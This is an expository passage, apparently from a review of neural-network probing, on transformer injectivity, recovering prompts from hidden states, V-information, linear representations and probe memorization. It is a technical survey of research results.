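Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the assumption with a theorem about transformers that read from left to right. They proved that, with probability one, the map from prompts to last-token states at the final layer is *injective*, meaning that any two different prompts produce different states. They assumed that the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, and that every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. They also assumed that the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

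The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. If a real-analytic function is zero throughout a small region of weight space, it is zero everywhere. So either the two prompts produce the same state for every choice of weights, or the weights for which this happens have zero volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has zero area.

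To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, they choose weights that make the last state equal to that token's vector plus its position vector. If the prompts differ earlier, they make one attention head copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the collision sets of all pairs together have zero volume, and random initial weights almost surely avoid them. Training could undo this only if a gradient step mapped a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. They show that a step can stretch and bend the space of weights but almost never flattens it.

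Exact collisions are fragile. In the two-bit network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) collide only because the weights on a and b in h₁ are exactly equal. If the weight on b changes from 1 to 1.01, these inputs produce 1 and 1.01, and the information about a rises from 0.5 bits back to 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in six language models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, far above the 10⁻⁶ threshold for a collision. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every vocabulary token in turn. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model. These tests cover a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the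 general claim depends on the theorem.

Another test added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each of 10,000 random Wikipedia passages. The last state was different for every passage, even though the next word is "dog" regardless of the passage.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately. At any given layer, either some pair of different prompts has the same last-token state for all weights, or every prompt has a different last-token state for almost all weights. The first case holds at layer 0, where the state is the same for all prompts that end in the same token.

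For the models the theorem covers, we therefore learn very little from finding that a layer contains some information. The last state at every injective layer determines any property that follows from the text of the prompt. This includes the prime factors of a large number in the prompt, even though extracting them would require factoring the number. The same is true before any training. Keller and Eisenmann left open whether Llama's late layers lose the information about whether a statement is true or only stop encoding it linearly, and the theorem supports the second answer.

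### Recovering the prompt

The theorem shows that an inverse exists, but gives no practical way to compute it from the last state alone. SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built, needs the states at all token positions of one layer. It exploits the fact that the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens:

1. For the first position, run candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state.
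2. Keep that token and repeat the search at the next position, with the recovered tokens as the start of the prompt.
3. Continue to the last position.

The number of trials needed to recover a prompt of T tokens is at most T times the vocabulary size, and gradients help choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT tolerates noise in each state of up to half the distance between the two closest candidates. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) overstates the result by describing SIPIT as working from the last token's state. Its description of stored states as a "functionally lossless copy" of the input does fit when a system keeps the states of all tokens.

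Later work on GPT-2 shows that a decoder can fail to recover information that a layer still contains. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for each token's vector by continuous optimisation and chose an actual token only at the end. With their baseline settings, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many final candidates, they recovered 97.5%. SIPIT reached 100% on the same task. Most of the failures involved common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. The states still contained these words, but the baseline search stopped too early to recover some of them.

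### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round both. A last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations, so at 16 bits each it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token contributes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are states, and some prompts must produce the same state. The theorem therefore cannot be literally true of the model as it runs. Nearly all such prompts are gibberish, however, and the calculation doesn't imply that any two ordinary texts share a state. Von Strauss notes that rounding during training also breaks the part of the proof about gradient steps.

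To test coarser rounding, von Strauss took states from up to 100,000 texts and rounded every activation to a fixed number of evenly spaced levels. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit rounding produced no collisions and 4-bit rounding produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in deeper layers. The largest activation at each layer set the spacing between levels, so a few extreme values could make the rounding very coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues studied models with rounded weights, without rounding the resulting states to 16 levels. They found no collisions with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and the smallest distances between states were larger than at full precision.

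The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because ReLU is not real-analytic. A hidden unit that computes relu(−a − b) outputs 0 for all four inputs of the two-bit network, and it still does after small changes to its weights, so these collisions occupy a region of weight space with positive volume. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, outputs about −0.16 at −1, where ReLU outputs 0. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known language models and found that all use real-analytic functions such as GELU. Classic image classifiers, including ResNet-50 and AlexNet, use ReLU.

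Pooling can also destroy information, whatever the activation function. If the model adds no position information at layer 0, the average of the token vectors there is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so no probe can distinguish the two sentences from their averages. A probe on averaged states can therefore miss information that the full layer contains.

The most important limit is that different prompts can produce states so similar that rounding erases the difference. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that if two prompts are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their final states become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. This happens because attention computes weighted averages, and one more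 copy of a token barely changes a long average. For example, a unit that averages a 0 followed by 300 ones holds 300/301 ≈ 0.99668, and with 301 ones it holds 301/302 ≈ 0.99669. The 16-bit format that many models use (bfloat16) can only represent numbers about 0.004 apart in this range, so it rounds both values to 0.99609.

In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the distances between the states for such sequences of repeated digits were close to the limit of machine precision at a length of around 50. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that distances are above zero but sets no minimum, and they don't show that collapse is common in ordinary text. In Nikolaou and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, the smallest distance grew with prompt length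 at first and then levelled off.

### The dispute over compression

An earlier dispute raised the question of which differences between states count. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby asked how the information in a layer changes during training, which the data processing inequality does not determine. They trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns of 12 bits each, with tanh activations in the hidden layers. To estimate the mutual information between the input and a layer, they sorted each activation into one of 30 equal-width bins between −1 and 1.

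The estimates showed a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random part of the data. They believed the compression largely explained how the networks avoided overfitting.

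Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that these claims about compression do not hold in general. Networks with tanh units showed a compression phase, but networks with linear units or ReLUs did not. The phase also appeared when each training step used the full dataset, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. They found no evident causal link between compression and performance on new data.

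The shape of tanh explains the difference. Suppose two inputs produce weighted sums of 1 and 2 in a unit. Their tanh values are 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into different bins. If training triples the weights, the sums become 3 and 6, and the tanh values become 0.995 and 0.99999. Both now fall into the top bin, so the estimate of mutual information drops although the two activations still differ. With ReLU, the same change moves the values further apart, from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6.

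Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained why the estimates could not have been tracking mutual information. In a network with no internal randomness and a strictly increasing activation function, such as tanh, each of finitely many inputs produces a different state in a layer for almost all choices of weights. The true mutual information between the layer and the input therefore stays constant throughout training, at 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely patterns, and is infinite for continuous inputs. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves flattened out at the constant value.

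But the binned estimates fell because the networks did change. During training, the states of inputs from the same class moved closer together, so more of them shared a bin. To study this clustering with a well-defined quantity, Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks that add a little random noise to every hidden unit. If two states differ by less than the noise, they are hard to tell apart, both for the later layers and for the researcher. On handwritten digits, a low level of noise left the number of errors unchanged at about 50. Mutual information with the input fell during training in some of the noisy networks, and its changes always tracked the clustering.

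The distinction between bins that are part of the network and bins used only to measure it also helps to explain later results. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, restricted the networks themselves to a limited set of values. They could therefore compute the mutual information exactly, and inputs that shared a bin had identical activations in the network. The output layer compressed in all their experiments, while compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function. Saxe and colleagues add that a network can compress the parts of the input irrelevant to its task even while its total information about the input rises, and that this happens during fitting. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training on one property made others harder to decode.

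So a measure of information can vary between the layers of a deterministic network only if it includes a rule for which differences between states count. Adding noise to the states or grouping them into bins makes differences count only above a minimum size. V-information instead limits which predictors can be used to extract information from a state.

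## Whether a simple probe can reach the information

Linear probes on ResNet-50 become more accurate with depth because they can extract more information from later layers. Mutual information cannot explain this trend, since it cannot grow from layer to layer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines the amount of information a probe can extract and calls it V-information.

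### Information for a limited observer

Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost worthless to anyone else. The definition therefore starts from a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors the observer can use. Each predictor f takes a layer state h and returns a probability for every value of the variable Z. The family must meet one condition, which they call optional ignorance. For any probabilities that a predictor in the family can return, the family must also include a predictor that returns those same probabilities for every input. Linear softmax probes meet this condition, because a probe with all its weights set to zero returns probabilities that depend only on its bias terms.

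The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Z|h) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(z|h)

(If the losses approach a limit without reaching it, the limit counts as the minimum.) The V-entropy H_V(Z) is the lowest loss without access to the state. *V-information* is the difference:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero if h and Z are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can differ depending on whether h is used to predict Z or Z to predict h, because some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

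Let V be the family of linear softmax probes. The probe's constant terms alone can match any set of label frequencies, so H_V(Z) equals H(Z), and the V-information is H(Z) minus the lowest cross-entropy loss of any linear probe. This difference is only a lower bound on mutual information, but when it is used to measure linear V-information, the only error comes from fitting and testing the probe on limited data. Xu and colleagues proved that this error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, as long as the family is not too complex. If Z is a number and the family consists of linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, V-information equals the variance of Z times R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Conditional probing uses the same approach to measure what a layer adds to the word embeddings, and *How High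 Is 0.6?* (2026) builds on it.

### Why computation can create V-information

Suppose a layer computes h′ = t(h). A probe f on h′ then predicts Z from h by computing f(t(h)). If the family V contains every predictor, it contains f(t(h)), so h must be at least as informative as h′, as the data processing inequality states. If V contains only linear probes, f(t(h)) may fall outside it, and h′ can be more informative than h. For example, if t decrypts an RSA-encrypted text and V is a set of language-processing programs, the programs can predict almost nothing from the encrypted text and much more from the decrypted one. The layers of an image classifier likewise do part of the decoding, which leaves less for the probe to compute.

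A linear layer cannot increase linear V-information. If h′ = Ah + c, a linear probe on h′ computes W(Ah + c) + b = (WA)h + (Wc + b), which is also a linear probe on h. So a real rise in linear accuracy with depth must come from the network's non-linear steps or, for a probe at a single token position, from information that attention has brought in from other positions.

In classical information theory, deterministic processing cannot add information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats this rule as one of three apparent paradoxes, which arise partly because the theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power. The paper proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The measure excludes content that merely looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

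### The two-bit network with a linear probe

The two-bit network, with inputs a and b and hidden units h₁ = relu(a + b) and h₂ = relu(a + b − 1), is small enough to work out these quantities by hand. A linear probe for a XOR b on the raw inputs, with score w₁a + w₂b + c, cannot get all four cases right. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). A correct probe would need negative scores for the first pair and positive scores for the second, which is impossible because the two sums are equal.

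The probe's lowest possible loss is 1 bit, which it reaches by giving both answers a probability of ½ on every input. It does this when all its weights are zero. Its errors (predicted probability minus label) on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are then +½, −½, −½ and +½. These sum to zero over all four inputs, over the two with a = 1 and over the two with b = 1, so the gradient is zero. Since the loss is convex, this is the global minimum. The label's entropy is also 1 bit, so linear V-information is zero.

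On the hidden layer, h₁ − 2h₂ equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs, which is exactly a XOR b. A linear probe with large enough weights can bring its loss as close to zero as one likes, so linear V-information is the full 1 bit. The layer has the opposite effect on the input a:

| Variable | Probe reads | Mutual information | Linear V-information | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a XOR b | inputs | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% |
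| a XOR b | hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| a | inputs | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| a | hidden layer | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 75% |

Two rows of the table have 75% accuracy, but V-information is zero in one and half a bit in the other. On the raw inputs, a probe can get three cases of XOR right by answering "1" whenever a + b exceeds 0.5. It is wrong about (1, 1), and more confidently than it is right about the rest. With the score a + b − 0.5, for example, its average loss is 1.13 bits, which is worse than answering ½ every time. A researcher who fits a probe to the raw inputs by minimising cross-entropy may therefore find 50% accuracy, even though another linear boundary would score 75%. On the hidden layer, a probe for a can give the right answer with near certainty for two of the inputs, and ½ for the two that the layer has merged.

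Accuracy can also miss information. Suppose a tenth of sentences have plural subjects, and a layer has two equally common states. In one state the subject is never plural, and in the other it is plural 20% of the time. The best answer is "singular" for both states, so accuracy is 90% with or without the layer. V-information is about 0.11 bits, because the layer improves the predicted probabilities even though it doesn't change the answers.

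### When a variable changes format

Computation can remove linear V-information as well as create it, without destroying the information itself. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, from BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, shows this in a real network. The network was trained to detect eight features of short texts, such as whether the text contains a person's name or mentions a food. After one layer, seven of the features are linear and one is not. Entrants had to find the nonlinear feature and work out its format.

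The linear probe failed on only one of the eight features, whether the text mentions a country. At this layer, which has 64 activations, its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance, while a small non-linear probe reached 0.99. Both probes scored about 0.99 or higher on the other seven features. The explanation involves how texts are arranged along the direction that encodes food. Texts that mention a food are on one side, and the rest are on the other. Texts that mention a country are close to the middle, while texts that mention no country are further out on either side.

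A simplified version has a single activation x:

| Text mentions | x |
|---|---|
| neither | −3 |
| a country | −1 |
| a food and a country | 1 |
| a food | 3 |

The sign of x gives the answer for food. For country, the texts with a country lie between those without, so no single threshold separates them, and linear V-information is zero if the four kinds of text are equally common. But x² is 1 for texts with a country and 9 for those without, so a probe that can square its input can classify every text correctly. In the actual network, the squared position along the food direction predicted country with an AUROC of 0.98. Food and country were statistically independent in the texts, so a correlation between them does not explain this result.

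Linear accuracy for country was about 0.99 at the layer before this point, 0.43 at this point and 0.96 at the layer after. The information must still have been present at the middle layer, because the network has no path around that layer and the data processing inequality rules out recovering lost information later. The layer profile alone might suggest that the information was lost and then recovered. In the simplified version, two ReLU units are enough to restore a linear format, because relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|. BlueDot deliberately offered a network that does not represent everything linearly, so the puzzle shows that such formats are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

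Other networks have developed non-linear formats in ordinary training. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral, and a recurrent network represents the position of a token in concentric layers. A linear probe can still read some information from a curve. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a linear softmax probe can name all of them correctly, because each day lies furthest out in its own direction. It can also pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because no straight line divides the circle that way.

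The choice of variable can matter as much as the shape. The survey describes a study by Nanda and colleagues (2023) of a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish white pieces from black ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When they were trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. A piece's colour depends jointly on whose piece it is and whose turn it is, much as XOR depends on two bits. A linear probe can therefore fail to read colour from a layer even when it can read both of these.

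Nobody can list all the possible formats in a large language model, but the way probe accuracy changes across layers can still provide a clue. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of several models, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, to identify the token at each position. Accuracy started high, fell to its lowest around the middle layers, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. They suggest that the middle layers temporarily re-encode the token.

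The partial recovery supports this reading. In a model that reads from left to right, a token's position can receive information only from earlier positions, which contain only what the preceding words reveal about the token. Unless those words made the token easy to guess, the information that reappeared had probably remained at its position. A profile that falls and stays low does not provide evidence that the information remained. Li and Subramani found that word identity became less accessible in later layers and that non-linear probes could extract more of it than linear ones, but they attribute some of the difference to memorization by the probes.

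### Reasons to care about linear access

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a reason to care whether a linear probe can extract the information a layer contains. A typical layer is a linear function followed by a non-linearity, so each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the current state. If a feature corresponds to a direction in that state, a single unit can pick it out with suitable weights, whereas a feature in another format needs more processing first.

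Elhage and colleagues also popularised the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of states. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all features that networks use have this form, from a weak one, on which some do. They regard the circular and onion-like examples as counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding features that lack this form doesn't show that no features have it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose to test the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. A feature counts as linearly represented if some linear function of the state predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance, which is what a linear probe tests. They treat whether the model uses the representation as a separate question.

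Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of transformers makes linear formats necessary. Attention copies information between positions through linear maps, and another linear map turns the final state into scores for the next token. They prove that any feature decoded through such a map must occupy the same subspace (a set of directions) in every context. To test the role of the linear output, they trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

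The experiment supports the idea that a linear output encourages a linear format, but it also shows that a network can work well without a linear format when whatever reads its state is non-linear. The theorem doesn't show that every feature in a transformer is linear, because its definition of a relevant feature already requires that a linear map can recover it. The argument is fairly convincing for the last layer, where the model's output step is linear. Lee and colleagues point out that other theoretical results on linear representations also apply only to the last layer, although experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. They consider this an open problem.

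### What the next layer could extract

In the two-bit network, linear V-information about a XOR b is zero at the inputs, but one layer of two ReLU units followed by a weighted sum computes it perfectly. The layer's first step is linear, as Elhage and colleagues say, but a non-linearity comes right after it. So when a linear probe fails to find a variable, the next layer may still be able to use it.

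Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, conclude that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the layer. The probe should be linear if that component is a linear output layer with a softmax, as in Alain and Bengio's original argument for linear probes, and an attention head if the component is an attention head. In the notation of V-information, V is the set of functions the component could compute with some choice of weights.

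They applied the principle to syntax trees, which show which word in a sentence depends on which. An attention head multiplies the state at one position by a matrix Q and the state at another by a matrix K, then takes the inner product of the results as a score for that pair of words. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The probe does the same with newly trained matrices. To get the probability of a whole tree, it multiplies the weights of all the dependencies in the tree and divides by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

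For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimate that sentences contain an average of 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees. Their probe could extract 28.0 of those bits, or 90%, from layer 7 of BERT. The best layers of two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, gave 82% and 89%. To compare their probe with the more restricted ones of earlier work, they also required K and Q to be equal, and the best result fell to 23 bits. A probe simpler than the component it stands in for can therefore underestimate how much information the network can access. These figures estimate what an attention head could extract, and the model's own heads may extract less. The weights produced by BERT's heads did not closely resemble syntax trees.

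A linear probe still has practical advantages, since its loss is convex and its results are easy to compare across papers. But which family of probes is most relevant depends on which component reads the layer.

### How much of its input each layer preserves

Most probes predict a label that the researcher has chosen, so they reveal little about everything else that a layer keeps or discards. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, instead used each layer's own input as the target. They studied convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every small patch of their input:

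1. Run images through the network and record one randomly chosen input patch per image at each layer.
2. Compute the layer's output for that patch, including the normalisation and the activation function.
3. Fit a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the output, using 40,000 images.
4. Measure R² on patches from another 8,000 images.

They call the result *recoverability*. It is 1 if the decoder reconstructs every patch exactly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average patch. Like V-information, it depends on the choice of decoder.

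If we treat both inputs of the two-bit network as the patch, the best linear guess for a from the hidden layer is h₁/2. This is exact for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and off by ½ for the other two input pairs. The mean squared error is 0.125 and the variance of a is 0.25, so R² is 0.5, and the same holds for b. Measured by Shannon information, however, the hidden layer keeps 1.5 of the 2 bits in the input, or 75%.

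Spiridonov and colleagues applied the method to nine image classifiers, including ResNet-50 and AlexNet. In seven of them, recoverability fell from about 1.0 at the first layer with filters larger than a single grid cell to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

Recoverability was more consistently related to a layer's effective compression than to its depth. Effective compression is the number of directions needed to account for 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet-50 with identical dimensions had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and effective compressions of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, respectively. The layer with a recoverability of 0.85 had an input that was unusually easy to compress.

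A layer's average recoverability also changed little in most networks when Spiridonov and colleagues replaced its trained weights with random ones and kept the same input patches. Averaged over layers, a linear decoder recovered less with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of the 13 networks (the nine classifiers and four trained on smaller images), but the largest difference was only 0.103, in AlexNet. Much of what a linear decoder fails to recover therefore seems to depend on the layer's shape and input rather than on the network learning to discard irrelevant detail.

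Information may still be present in a layer when recoverability is low. In layers that compress their input, non-linear decoders recovered more information as they were made larger, so the linear figures are lower bounds. The method also reads the output at only one location, and neighbouring outputs, which depend on overlapping patches, may contain information missing from that location.

R² also gives more weight to the directions in which patches vary most, while mutual information counts even small variations that stand out from the noise. In a simplified Gaussian model of one ResNet-18 layer, with a little noise added, the trained filters preserved 206 bits about the input and random filters preserved 261. In two deeper layers the trained filters again preserved fewer bits than random filters, but at low noise a linear decoder reconstructed more of the variance from the trained filters.

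Spiridonov and colleagues checked how often such reversals occur on tiny black-and-white patches, for which they could calculate the information exactly after adding noise. They compared pairs of encoders, one trained on a labelling task and one random. The ranking from a linear decoder matched the ranking by exact information in 68% of pairs, and the ranking from the best possible decoder matched it in 90%.

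## How much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can reach high accuracy partly by storing facts about its training examples. Even a linear probe can store many of these facts if the layer is wide, though researchers often prefer linear probes because they seem too simple to do so.

### What a linear probe can memorize

Suppose N layer states have d activations each, and every state receives one of two labels. There are 2^N possible labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce without error:

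C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose i), with i running from 0 to d − 1

The formula holds if the states are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. With a constant term, the boundary no longer has to pass through the origin, which has the same effect as adding one activation. A probe with a constant can therefore reproduce C(N, d + 1) labellings.

The proof adds one state at a time. Each labelling of the first N states that some boundary reproduces yields two labellings of N + 1 states if such a boundary can also pass exactly through the new state, because a tiny shift then puts that state on either side. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings yield two. This gives C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and repeating the step gives the formula. For the four inputs of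 the two-bit network, the formula gives C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. No linear probe can reproduce the other two, a XOR b and its opposite.

For a layer with 4,096 activations and 4,000 examples, the sum includes every non-zero term and equals 2^3,999, so C is 2^4,000. A linear probe can therefore fit every possible labelling perfectly, including one from coin tosses. The share of labellings it can fit falls to one half at two examples per weight, or 8,194 examples here. Cover proposed this ratio as the capacity of such a classifier. The share falls steeply around this point, from about 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400, according to the normal approximation in Orhan (2014), *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

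Testing the probe on held-out data reveals this kind of memorization. A linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,001 states, so after it has fitted 4,000 coin tosses, its boundary can still move to put a new state on either side. The training labels don't determine the new state's label, and accuracy on new examples is about 50%.

Testing a probe on held-out data does not reveal whether it has memorized facts that also help on the test set. The most common of these are facts about single words, since most words in a test sentence usually also occur in the training sentences. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, tested a lookup table that tags each word according to its labels in the training set, without using any layer states. It assigned the correct part of speech to 86% of test words in English, 87% in Finnish and 72% in Marathi. A probe with 86% accuracy in English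 may therefore have extracted only the identity of each word from the layer.

### How many examples a probe needs

More training examples make it harder for a probe to fit arbitrary labels, but there is no agreed number. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They used a bound from learning theory to estimate how many are enough. With probability 1 − δ, the fitted probe's accuracy is within

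√(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n)

of the best possible accuracy, where n is the number of training examples and |F| is the number of different probes the weights can express. For 4,096 activations and a margin of five points, they arrive at 40,000 examples.

That figure seems to come from a miscount. Zhu and colleagues take |F| to be 2^32 × 4,097, because each of the 4,097 weights can take 2^32 values. But the weights vary independently, so the number of combinations is 2^32 to the power of 4,097. With that number, the same formula requires about 73 million examples, far more than anyone uses, so it is too loose to guide practice.

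Their experiments on test set size are more useful. They compared pairs of probes using McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that exactly one of the two gets right, and required at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Ordinary BERT and a copy trained further on scrambled text differed by about 13 points, and 256 test examples were enough to detect the gap. BERT and averaged GloVe word vectors differed by about three points at predicting a sentence's tense, for which 1,024 examples were too few but 4,096 were enough. On another task, even 16,384 examples were too few to reliably distinguish a linear probe from one with a hidden layer.

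### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can memorize facts about words. For a part-of-speech task with 45 tags, they built a *control task* as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the corpus, draw one tag at random, using the tags' real frequencies.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
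3. Train the same kind of probe on the same layer states to predict these random tags, and test it on held-out sentences.

If "bank" happens to draw the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb everywhere. No rule of grammar predicts this, so the probe has to work out from the state which word it is looking at and remember that word's tag. The highest accuracy one can expect is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang then define

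selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of context-free word vectors. The training set had 39,832 sentences, or about 950,000 words. These are the results for the first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
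| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The layer has 1,024 activations, so the linear probe has about 46,000 adjustable numbers and the probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. The larger probe is 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. This shows that it could have memorized the real tags, and that its accuracy is weak evidence of anything beyond word identity. It didn't necessarily memorize them, because real tags follow rules that are quicker to learn than thousands of separate facts. The linear probe also learned most of the random tags, so making a probe linear does little by itself to prevent memorization.

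Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Penalizing large weights and using less training data also raised selectivity at some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not improve selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, the larger probe's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

On a harder task, the probe had to find which word each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, a random draw decides whether each word always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random attachments (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. Hewitt and Liang accept that the more complex probe may be the better choice here, since the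 simpler one may be unable to use some information about syntax.

### Two layers change places

Ranking two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With linear probes, ELMo's first recurrent layer had higher part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). The order also reversed when the probes had a hidden layer.

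Subtracting selectivity from part-of-speech accuracy gives the accuracy on the random tags, which is 71.2% at the first layer and 65.2% at the second. The second layer therefore leads in selectivity only because probes have more trouble memorizing words from it. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to find in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it as a clue to the part of speech. If so, the first layer's lead of 0.6 points in part-of-speech accuracy is weak evidence that it represents grammar better than the second, but the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't establish the opposite.

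### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel and colleagues, in their paper on probing as the estimation of mutual information, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. Their argument has three premises:

1. The purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the layer state and the variable.
2. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on that information, and the bound is too low by the divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones.
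3. Among probes on the same layer, the one with the lowest loss has the smallest divergence, however complex it is.

It follows that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, and that restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether high accuracy means that the layer encodes grammar or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false choice, because a probe reveals the information in the states by learning the task from them.

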